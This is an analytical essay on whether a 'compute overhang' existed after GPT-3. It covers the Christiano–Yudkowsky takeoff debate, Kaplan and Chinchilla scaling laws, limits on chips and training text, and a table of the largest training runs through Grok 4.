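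The low cost of running a trained model may matter most. GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one, so the compute used to train it on 300 billion tokens could generate about 900 billion, enough to fill nearly nine million books. At Jones's estimate of 500 pages per dollar, $5 million would buy 2.5 billion pages, a similar amount. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the estimate based on operations is somewhat high.

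Even so, a firm that owns the chips for training a model can use them to run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Spending more gradually would not remove this gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to run one copy, because it comes from how neural networks are trained. But the gap would make a sudden improvement more disruptive, since the firm would get thousands of improved systems at once.

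### Whether investors would leave such a gap

Jones's fear depends on investors overlooking something valuable for a long time and then paying for it all at once. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought investment was more likely to follow demonstrated returns and rise smoothly. In an earlier essay on AI "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful, he argued that if someone can raise a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one. The weaker AI would still transform the world, and its owner would enjoy six months of "absurd profits".

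The same reasoning applies to the weaker AI, so someone should have spent a quarter of X six months before that. Christiano meant the six months as an illustration, but at that rate spending would grow fourfold a year and close a hundredfold gap in about 40 months, so smooth growth can still be very fast. The argument also uses one of Jones's premises against his conclusion. If GPT-3 had obvious commercial value, a firm could profit from a model ten times larger and had no need to go straight to one a hundred times larger.

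Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that AI could go from harmless to superhuman very quickly, went through the essay line by line before the two men debated it. He had disagreed with Hanson over similar questions in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which each invention helped people make the next.

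In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that there would probably be a slightly worse AI before a very powerful one. He denied that investors would necessarily respond to it, because the weaker system might not produce the exciting result that persuaded a board to spend $100 million on scaling. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or the currency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. Small differences in a technology can make large differences in what it earns. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if the ratio is 1.001.

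Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would stop weaker systems from earning much. A company might build a good self-driving car but not be allowed to put it on the road. Its backers would then have little reason to fund a larger system, even if that system would be far more capable.

The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are weaker evidence about language models than they appear, because both became more valuable as more people used them, which helped them pull far ahead of competitors with similar ideas. A language model with half the training compute of another should still be able to do much of the same work. But the examples show that investors cannot simply infer the value of a new technology from the value of its predecessor, and Christiano's argument requires their estimates to be fairly close.

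Go was a better test, because a small field had suddenly received a lot of money. Yudkowsky regarded DeepMind's AlphaGo as a break with the previous trend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break, and attributed the rapid progress to the move from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. Six days later, in a conversation that also included the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano said that fast progress at Go had been possible because there was "extremely little investment" in playing it.

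Christiano's explanation of Go is close to Jones's explanation of language models. Both men believed that people can improve a neglected technology quickly by spending more on it, but they differed over how long AI would stay neglected. Christiano guessed that the relevant technologies were receiving perhaps $1 billion a year in 2021, and he expected investment to grow until the supply of skilled workers became the main limit. He thought that by the time AI could transform the world, a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research, and could not surprise it as DeepMind had surprised the makers of Go programs.

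Christiano's view therefore allows for a jump soon after GPT-3, while budgets were still small, but makes one less likely later, when the consequences would be more serious. He did, however, think a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. He was talking about the use of AI, but unspent money could have a similar effect if firms held it back until the models were already dangerous.

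### What a sudden budget could buy

A company's board can approve a hundredfold larger budget more easily than its staff can spend it well. If many firms want chips at once, the price per operation rises, and part of the extra money goes to the sellers. If the price doubles, a hundredfold larger budget buys only 50 times the compute. Jones had already recognised that a few projects scaled up a hundredfold could use up Nvidia's output, so some price increase or delay was likely.

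Supply was more flexible over a longer period. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly for video games, and factories could switch to new designs fairly easily. By 2026 that slack was gone, and a firm with unspent money could no longer assume there would be chips to buy. Rents for four-year-old H100s, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, had begun to rise when they would normally have fallen.

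The added compute also has to make models more capable. Under the scaling law for GPT-3, 100 times the compute lowers the prediction error by only about 20%, and the law doesn't predict what a model with that error could do. Branwen answered "I don't know" to his own question about what larger models would learn.

The number of researchers was another limit. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec described a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations achieve human-level AI in year 20. If the field fires all but ten of them and spends the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, and conceded that if someone gave a few researchers enormous computing power overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". Hanson pointed out that if a large workforce could do the research just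 as well in a short time, the best plan would be to stop research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

A firm in 2020 would have started with a working design, so it would have faced less trial and error than Moravec's ten researchers. It would still have had to learn how to train across many more chips. The resulting delays would have spread the effects of the spending gap over a longer period, but would not have closed the gap.

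### Whether to spend the money early

If the danger is a sudden jump, one possible remedy is to spend more now. *Are we in an AI overhang?* opens with a remark by orthonormal, a LessWrong user who had been writing about the successive GPT models, that "it at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". Suppose a firm could pay at most 100 times what the largest training run so far has cost. If someone trains a model with ten times that run's compute today, only a tenfold jump remains, and researchers can study that model before anyone builds the largest one.

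The argument is strongest against a complete halt. If firms stop training large models for five years while the price per operation halves every two years, the first model trained after the halt will use 5.7 times the compute of the last one before it, even on the same budget. If they keep training at a constant budget, each new model uses the cheaper chips as they arrive, so the gains from falling prices don't build up unused.

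The main objection is that the limit on what a firm could spend can rise. A successful model ten times larger than its predecessors may persuade investors to raise that limit tenfold. The gap between actual and possible spending would then be a hundredfold again, but models would already be ten times larger and safety researchers would have had less time to prepare. More spending also encourages manufacturers to build more chip factories, so the supply of computing grows faster than if AI firms had waited.

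Later experience supports much of this objection. Second Thoughts describes how success at OpenAI and Anthropic brought in more investment, and how chip makers responded to the shortage by building new factories. But the same article reports a common expectation that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030, after which computing power could not keep growing at its current rate. By then, early spending would have left little idle capacity for a later jump, but it would also have made AI far more powerful than if the firms had spent less.

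## Could more money have bought a much better model in 2020?

A firm that wanted to spend $500 million on a training run in mid-2020 could have partly predicted what it would get. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) had given formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, the amount of training text and the training compute. OpenAI used them to plan GPT-3. The formulas predicted the error well, but the accompanying rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text was wrong, which nobody showed until 2022.

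### The formulas of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the test text and expressed in units called nats. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

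The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could make it deep and narrow or shallow and wide, changing the proportions by a factor of 40, with little effect on the loss. Size, text and compute mattered a great deal, and each followed a simple law as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ compute in PFLOPS-days)^0.050

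Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The returns diminish predictably, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends levelling off.

Anyone with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much text. Large models learned more from each token, so the most efficient approach was to train a very large one and stop when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Brown and colleagues followed this advice and trained GPT-3 on far fewer tokens than was usual for a model of its size.

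### Where the formulas contradicted each other

The laws for compute and text cannot both hold forever. If developers follow the rule and add text slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than any model could reach on that text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. This limit, at less than three times GPT-3's compute, was the one Jones could not explain away.

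They warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and switching between two slightly different formulas in the paper changes it by nearly that much. The formulas give the amount of text that an efficient run uses as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens or 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens, where C is compute in PFLOPS-days. The two laws cross at about 106,000 PFLOPS-days with the first formula, which would have left room for a run 29 times the size of GPT-3's, and at about 11,000 with the second, which would have left room for one only three times the size.

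The blogger nostalgebraist thought the limit was real and close. In *the scaling inconsistency*, a post from later in 2020, nostalgebraist compares training to working a quarry. A bigger model is like a better machine because it learns more from each token the first time it reads it. While the machine is poor, improving it is the best way to get more stone. Once it extracts nearly everything in a single pass, only a bigger quarry helps, meaning more text. Kaplan's rule depends on stopping training 10% short of the model's eventual best, but a sufficiently efficient model gets closer than that before it has read all its text once. New results from OpenAI suggested that the full-sized GPT-3 was near this stage, and nostalgebraist concluded that scaling on text alone would "not continue productively much past GPT-3".

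Branwen had already answered an earlier version of this objection in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, saying that the crossing might be as high as a million PFLOPS-days. That figure was too high, since a factor of ten either way gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 PFLOPS-days, which already included GPT-3. Branwen also thought that GPT-3's passages, twice as long as those Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used, gave it more to learn from and had probably moved the limit further away. Another commenter pointed to a result in the paper's appendix that suggested the effect of passage length was less simple. A model that handled only eight tokens predicted the first eight better than a model with the same number of parameters that handled 1,024.

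The contradiction came from the rule for dividing compute. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that to control overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training text, the text should grow as compute to the power 0.54, twice the exponent in their rule. If text grows that fast, the lowest loss it allows falls at almost the same rate as the compute law predicts, and the two never cross. So nostalgebraist was right that text had to grow much faster, and Branwen was right that the curve had further to go.

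### How large a step the curve promised

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen worked out what would happen if the curve that puts GPT-3's loss at 1.73 continued for another factor of 1,000:

loss with 1,000 times the compute = 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) = 1.24

That is a fall of 28%. Branwen compared it with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had supposedly halved the loss from about 3.3, and asked what a further improvement of around 30% would bring.

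But the halving comes from mixing bits and nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, meaning that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely tokens. Branwen converted this to a loss with a logarithm to base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. Kaplan's formula relating loss to model size also gives 2.30 nats for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had therefore cut GPT-2's loss by about a quarter.

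The correction strengthens Branwen's case. Another thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by less than the mistaken figure of a half, but by slightly more than the actual 25% fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The hundredfold increase Jones expected would reduce the loss by 20%, to 1.39. That is not far short of the 25% fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which also took roughly a hundred times more compute. In absolute terms the gap is wider, with a fall of 0.34 nats compared with 0.57.

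A loss of 1.39 may also have been impossible to reach at any price. Kaplan and colleagues speculated that 1.7, the loss at which their scaling laws crossed, might be the limit set by the inherent unpredictability of language. GPT-3's loss was already close to that.

It was also unclear how useful a lower loss would be. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected how larger models might do on the tests in the GPT-3 paper, but warned that the scaling laws don't directly predict those results, because the tests differ from the task of predicting the next token. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist imagined that most of the abilities people mean by general intelligence might depend on the last small reductions in loss, far beyond the reach of any affordable model. Enthusiasts for scaling argued that GPT-3 was plainly more intelligent than GPT-2, so the next increase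 should help as well. One precedent is weak support for spending $500 million, though better than none. Kaplan and colleagues raised the possibility that smooth progress in the loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in what models can do, so the next model could have been either a disappointment or a surprise.

### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested the rule for dividing compute. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

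"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget. One method trained models of many sizes on the same budget, giving smaller models more text, and found the size with the lowest loss. Repeating this for nine budgets showed that the best size rose as compute to the power 0.49 and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and of 0.46 and 0.54. These results meant that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The best ratio was about 20 tokens for each parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

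Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly in how they handled the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of text. Engineers lower it gradually during a run, and much of the final improvement comes when it is small. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and treated the prediction error partway through a long run as the result of a shorter run. That error was too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, most above 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

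DeepMind tested the new rule at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

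Hoffmann and colleagues compared only this one pair of large models, which differed in optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) as well as size. But their main finding, that text and parameters should grow at about the same rate, has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams found the same, although the best ratio of text to parameters depends on the quality of the text.

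Chinchilla's training compute, 5.76 × 10^23 operations, was only 1.8 times GPT-3's, and would have cost about $9 million at GPT-3's estimated price per operation. So for less than twice the money, someone in 2020 could perhaps have trained a far better model than GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU. Chinchilla's higher ratio of training text to network size doesn't explain all of the improvement. Gopher was trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3 and scored 16 points higher, with a bigger network and a different collection of text. OpenAI could have afforded to train a model like Chinchilla in 2020 without a budget like Google's or Amazon's, but it didn't know how to divide the compute between network size and training text.

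That knowledge was also cheap to acquire. The largest of the nine fixed compute budgets in the valley experiments was 3 × 10^21 operations per run, about 1% of GPT-3's training compute, or roughly $50,000.

### A hundred GPT-3s, divided in different ways

If a firm had accepted Jones's argument in July 2020 and paid for 100 times GPT-3's compute, or 3.14 × 10^25 operations, it would have funded the $500 million run in Jones's $1 billion project. Under Kaplan's rule, the model would grow by a factor of 100^0.73, or 29, and the training text by 100^0.27, or 3.5, giving about 5 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 510 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Jones's plan falls between the two because he assumed that text grows with the square root of compute, which is close to Hoffmann's exponent, but started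 from GPT-3's low ratio of tokens to parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that makes it possible to compare the plans:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when it is trained on too little text. The formula's losses cannot be compared with the 1.73 and 1.39 above because they are for a different collection of text.

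| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.00 |
| 100 GPT-3s, Kaplan's rule | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.2 | 1.89 |
| 100 GPT-3s, Jones's square-root rule | 1.75 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| 100 GPT-3s, Chinchilla's ratio | 510 billion | 10 trillion | 20 | 1.83 |

By this formula, about four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from training on too little data, and the rest came from the model's limited size. Following Kaplan's rule would have meant spending most of the money on making the model larger, which was the smaller problem. The result would still have been a better model, with about two-thirds of the improvement in loss that the best plan offered.

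A firm could have had the same improvement for much less money. With ten times GPT-3's compute and Chinchilla's ratio, the formula gives a loss of 1.88, slightly better than Kaplan's rule achieves with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* re-estimated the formula's constants, and with the new values, matching the Kaplan result takes about 20 times GPT-3's compute. A firm that followed the best published advice of 2020 would therefore have paid $500 million for a model it could have had for $50 million to $100 million. It would also have had to run 5 trillion parameters, 29 times as many as GPT-3 had, for every word the model wrote.

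These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond its data, since the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters. But Microsoft and Nvidia did train a model with more parameters than GPT-3 and no more text. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. In the comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, it scored only slightly higher than GPT-3 on three tests: 80.2% to 78.9% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations; 76.6% to 76.2% on LAMBADA; and 47.9% to 46.8% on RACE-h, a set of school reading-comprehension questions. It did much better only on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with 78.2% to 60.5%. In 2020, these results would have been weak support for a budget a hundred times larger.

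### Was there enough text?

The better plan was also harder to supply with text. OpenAI collected about 499 billion tokens for GPT-3. The model read some parts of the collection several times, but less than half of the largest part. Kaplan's rule would have required two passes through the collection, while Chinchilla's ratio called for 20 times as much text as OpenAI had.

In *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist doubted that so much good text existed, mistakenly writing that the whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was 410 billion tokens. That was what remained after Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl down to 570 gigabytes. At the same number of tokens per byte, the unfiltered archive held about 32 trillion tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens would have meant keeping almost a third of it, whereas OpenAI had kept just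 over 1%.

Much of what OpenAI threw away was duplicated or badly written, and Brown and colleagues had found that lightly filtered web text was worse training data. If better text needs fewer tokens per parameter, as *Chinchilla Scaling* suggests, worse text probably needs more. The discussion under nostalgebraist's post was mainly about whether specialised collections could make up the shortfall. Nostalgebraist argued that a general crawl covers many subjects without anyone having to list them, while a large archive of computer code would mainly improve how a model handles code. A commenter replied that GitHub, the biggest such archive, also holds arguments, bug reports, banned books and plans for protests, and that a model could learn much of what it needed from them.

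A smaller run would have been easier to supply with text. With ten times GPT-3's compute, Chinchilla's ratio gives about 160 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens. The best $50 million model of 2020 would have been slightly smaller than GPT-3 and trained on eleven times as much text. To get that text from Common Crawl alone, a firm would have had to keep about a tenth of the archive.

### Chips and the connections between them

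GPT-3 was already too big for any single GPU. Li pointed out that models were growing tenfold a year, much faster than GPU memory, and that engineers would have to split every large model across many GPUs. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would fill about 15 of the largest GPUs of the time, which had 48 gigabytes each. The 510-billion-parameter model would have needed 43, and the 5-trillion-parameter model more than 400, not counting the extra memory that training takes. Branwen noted that Microsoft had software that could handle training at the scale of a trillion parameters. However, running such software is much easier than finishing a useful model with it.

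Kaplan and colleagues predicted that a run with 100 times the compute would need only about 15% more sequential updates. Each update would cover three times as much text and train a far larger model, so engineers could split the added work among more chips without making the run much longer. They said they were not very confident in this prediction for models much better than the ones they had tested. Chinchilla's ratio would require many more updates. If each update covered three times as much text as GPT-3's did, training on 10 trillion tokens would take over a million updates, compared with about 94,000 for GPT-3.

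Li estimated that training GPT-3 took 355 V100-years, so a run a hundred times larger would have occupied 35,500 V100s for a year. Breakdowns alone would have been a serious problem. If each chip failed once every five years, as an illustrative rate, one would fail about every 75 minutes, and the engineers would need software that kept the run going without losing work. A firm could have written that software, though probably not in the months that Jones allowed.

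The supply of chips was less of an obstacle than Jones feared, at least for one buyer. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2020, so GPT-3's $5 million worth of V100s was less than half a percent of a quarter's sales, not the 1% that Jones had estimated. For the financial year that ended in January 2021, Nvidia reported $6.7 billion, including networking equipment from Mellanox, which it had just bought. On Jones's figures, a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would need $500 million worth of chips if it lasted a year, or about 7% of that year's revenue, and about 30% if it lasted three months. Three firms each trying to finish in three months would have needed nearly all the chips Nvidia sold to data centres that year. One project over a year or two was therefore possible, but Jones's forecast of several within months was close to impossible.

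Google could avoid this queue by training on its own TPUs, as DeepMind later did with Gopher and Chinchilla. In July 2020 Google announced that it had built a training machine from 4,096 TPUs, with a peak speed of about 430 PFLOPS. Running at half that speed, the machine would have needed about 17 days to train GPT-3, about six months for a run ten times larger, and more than four and a half years for a run a hundred times larger. To finish the largest run within a year, Google would have had to dedicate five such machines to it, either by building them or by taking TPUs from its other products.

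### How much of the gap firms could have used

One can argue that most of the hundredfold gap was usable. The scaling curve did not break where Kaplan and colleagues feared it might. Even their mistaken rule would have given a firm about two-thirds of the possible improvement in loss, using text that OpenAI had mostly collected already. A single determined buyer could have found the chips. A firm with $1 billion could also have run hundreds of small experiments first, for at most a few percent of the budget, and might well have discovered Chinchilla's ratio in 2020.

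However, no one discovered Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters for two years, including the laboratories with the most reason to look for it. A firm in a hurry would have used the rule already published and then had to split a 5-trillion-parameter model across tens of thousands of chips, with little experience of anything larger than GPT-3. The resulting model would have been too expensive for most of its customers. The cost of running a model is also a reason to train on even more text than Chinchilla's ratio provides. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A firm that expects to run a model heavily does better with a smaller one trained on more text, which was the resource firms had least of.

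The evidence suggests that more money would have helped in 2020, but only up to a point. A run with ten to twenty times GPT-3's compute would have cost $50 million to $100 million and probably produced a much better model. The only thing missing was knowledge of the right ratio of model size to training data, which a careful firm could have acquired for a few million dollars. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have required about 10 trillion tokens of decent text, which nobody had collected. Without that text, a firm could have spent another $400 million and got a bigger model that was hardly any better at predicting text.

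## Training runs since GPT-3

A large firm could have paid for ten times GPT-3's compute in 2020. As far as outsiders know, nobody trained a model with that much until OpenAI built GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Google DeepMind passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in December 2023, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, passed 1,000 times in February 2025.

### The largest runs

The compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of several thousand AI models. The costs cover only the final training run. "Rented" means the price of the chip-hours at cloud rates, and "owned" means the hardware's depreciation during the run plus the cost of electricity.

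| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | $4.6 million rented, about $2 million owned |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | $6 million rented |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 | $4 million rented |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | $16 million rented |
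| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 (first above 10) | $40 million owned |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 (first above 100) | $30 million owned |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 (first above 1,000) | $340 million rented |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 | $490 million by either method |

Four of these costs are rough calculations. Those for Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher and PaLM are calculated as if the models were trained on Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100, running at 40% of its peak speed and rented at Google's 2022 price of about $2.90 an hour, although Gopher and PaLM ran on Google's own TPUs. The cost for Grok 3 is calculated as if xAI paid the same price per operation as for Grok 4.

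GPT-4 passed the tenfold mark by a wide margin, but the newer estimate for Grok 3 is only about 11% above the thousandfold mark. If that estimate is slightly too high, Grok 4 was the first model to pass the thousandfold mark. *Compute-intensive models* gave an earlier estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3, based on the size of xAI's cluster and the company's statement that the model took around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2.

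Announcements also lag behind training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. DeepMind had trained Gopher with twice GPT-3's compute by the end of 2020, about seven months after GPT-3 was published, while outsiders were still remarking that nobody had responded. It published Gopher a year later.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, record training compute grew an average of 4.2-fold a year. The first eightfold increase, from GPT-3 to PaLM, took 22 months, and the next, from PaLM to GPT-4, took 11. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of fivefold a year since 2020, but it tracks the five largest language models at each date rather than only the record. GPT-3 used almost ten times the compute of T5, so the group started from a lower base than the record did.

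Training compute for frontier AI models of all kinds grew faster before 2018 than after. Epoch AI's tentative explanation bears on Jones's argument. Until about 2018, researchers' experiments used only part of the computing hardware they already had, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Training runs beyond roughly 10^22 operations required large dedicated clusters and better chips. GPT-3 took about 30 times that much compute. If the explanation is right, developers had used up the easiest overhang before GPT-3, and firms could close the remaining gap only by buying or building hardware for the purpose.

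### How long it took to match GPT-3

Most organisations that matched GPT-3 took one to two years to do so, even though OpenAI had published its design. DeepMind was the quickest, with Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3. Other companies had models roughly comparable to GPT-3 from May 2021. In August 2021, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which took 1.2 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

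Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and released OPT-175B in May 2022, nearly two years after the original. In July, a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face released BLOOM, backed by more than $3 million of French public money for computing. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3, but its largest model by then, GPT-NeoX-20B, used only 30% as much compute. By September 2022 there were about 13 models in GPT-3's class, and companies had probably built or helped to build all of them.

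Lack of money does not explain why Meta took so long. The final run for OPT-175B used 1,024 A100s and cost roughly $1.7 million, and a core team of 11 people completed the project in about 78 days. The project would have been harder a year earlier, because the A100 was up to six times as efficient as the older V100 and Nvidia's researchers did not publish their methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips until April 2021. But at a company of Meta's size, these obstacles explain a delay of only months, and they did not delay DeepMind.

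### Why parameter counts mislead

Google's Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, has 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, but it did not overtake GPT-3 in training compute. The model is sparse, meaning that many of its layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one of them. Most of the parameters are not used for that token, so they add nothing to the compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database's methods, therefore counts only the active experts.

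GLaM, another sparse model that Google published in December 2021, shows how large the error can be. It has 1.2 trillion parameters, but each token uses only about 97 billion of them, and Google trained it on about 600 billion tokens:

6 × (97 × 10^9) × (600 × 10^9) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

GLaM used only slightly more training compute than GPT-3. Calculating its compute from all 1.2 trillion parameters gives 4.3 × 10^24 operations, which would wrongly make it the first model to pass ten times GPT-3's compute.

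Parameter counts can be a poor guide to compute even among dense models, because developers changed how much text they trained on. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters and PaLM has 540 billion, but PaLM took about three times the compute because Google trained it on about three times as much text. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, a quarter fewer than PaLM, but took 15 times as much compute.

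### How outsiders estimate compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the number of training tokens, anyone can count the operations as for GPT-3. Otherwise, Epoch AI works from the chips and the length of the run, as OpenAI did in *AI and compute*, with a utilisation that is typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For GPT-4 the hardware details come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats the leaked figures of about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. With an A100's peak speed of 312 TFLOPS, a run of 95 days and a utilisation of 33%, the sum is

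25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10^12) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

When even the hardware is secret, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve for each test to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would produce the secret model's scores. The institute checked the method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. The method fails for reasoning models, which use extra compute while they answer and so score better than their training compute would suggest.

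Each entry in the database carries one of three labels. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that a "likely" figure may rest on a detailed leak or an engineer's remark in a podcast. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label allows GPT-4's training compute to be anywhere from 2 to 2,000 times GPT-3's. This range is too wide to be realistic, since training on the 25,000 chips would have taken three days at the lower end and eight years at the upper end.

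The estimates have become less reliable since 2023, because the leading developers stopped publishing training details. Epoch AI's list of models up to mid-2025 names 33 that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. Epoch rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight of the models have no estimate. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations and Epoch's main database gives 2.1 × 10^26, which are about 200 and 670 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

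Secrecy probably distorts the dates in the table more than the order of the models. A developer can hide a run by not announcing the model, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. If the compute estimates are right, someone had passed each mark by the date listed, and possibly earlier.

### After Grok 4

Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in autumn 2026, more than a year after its release. If no run has been larger, the record has grown by only about 3.1-fold a year since GPT-3.

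A pause in 2025 is plausible. According to Transformer, GPT-5's pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data, used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The data analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Developers had also found they could improve an existing model by training it to reason through problems, at a small fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run. Josh You did not expect a new run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

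By late 2026, a chip shortage is a weaker explanation. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips xAI used to train Grok 4. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many H100s would complete 10^27 operations in about 20 days.

Some developers may already have matched Grok 4's training compute without disclosing it. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were designed for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That is about 670 to 1,700 times GPT-3's, with the upper end slightly above Grok 4's. The guess is based on the hardware available in 2024, so it is weaker evidence than anything in the table.

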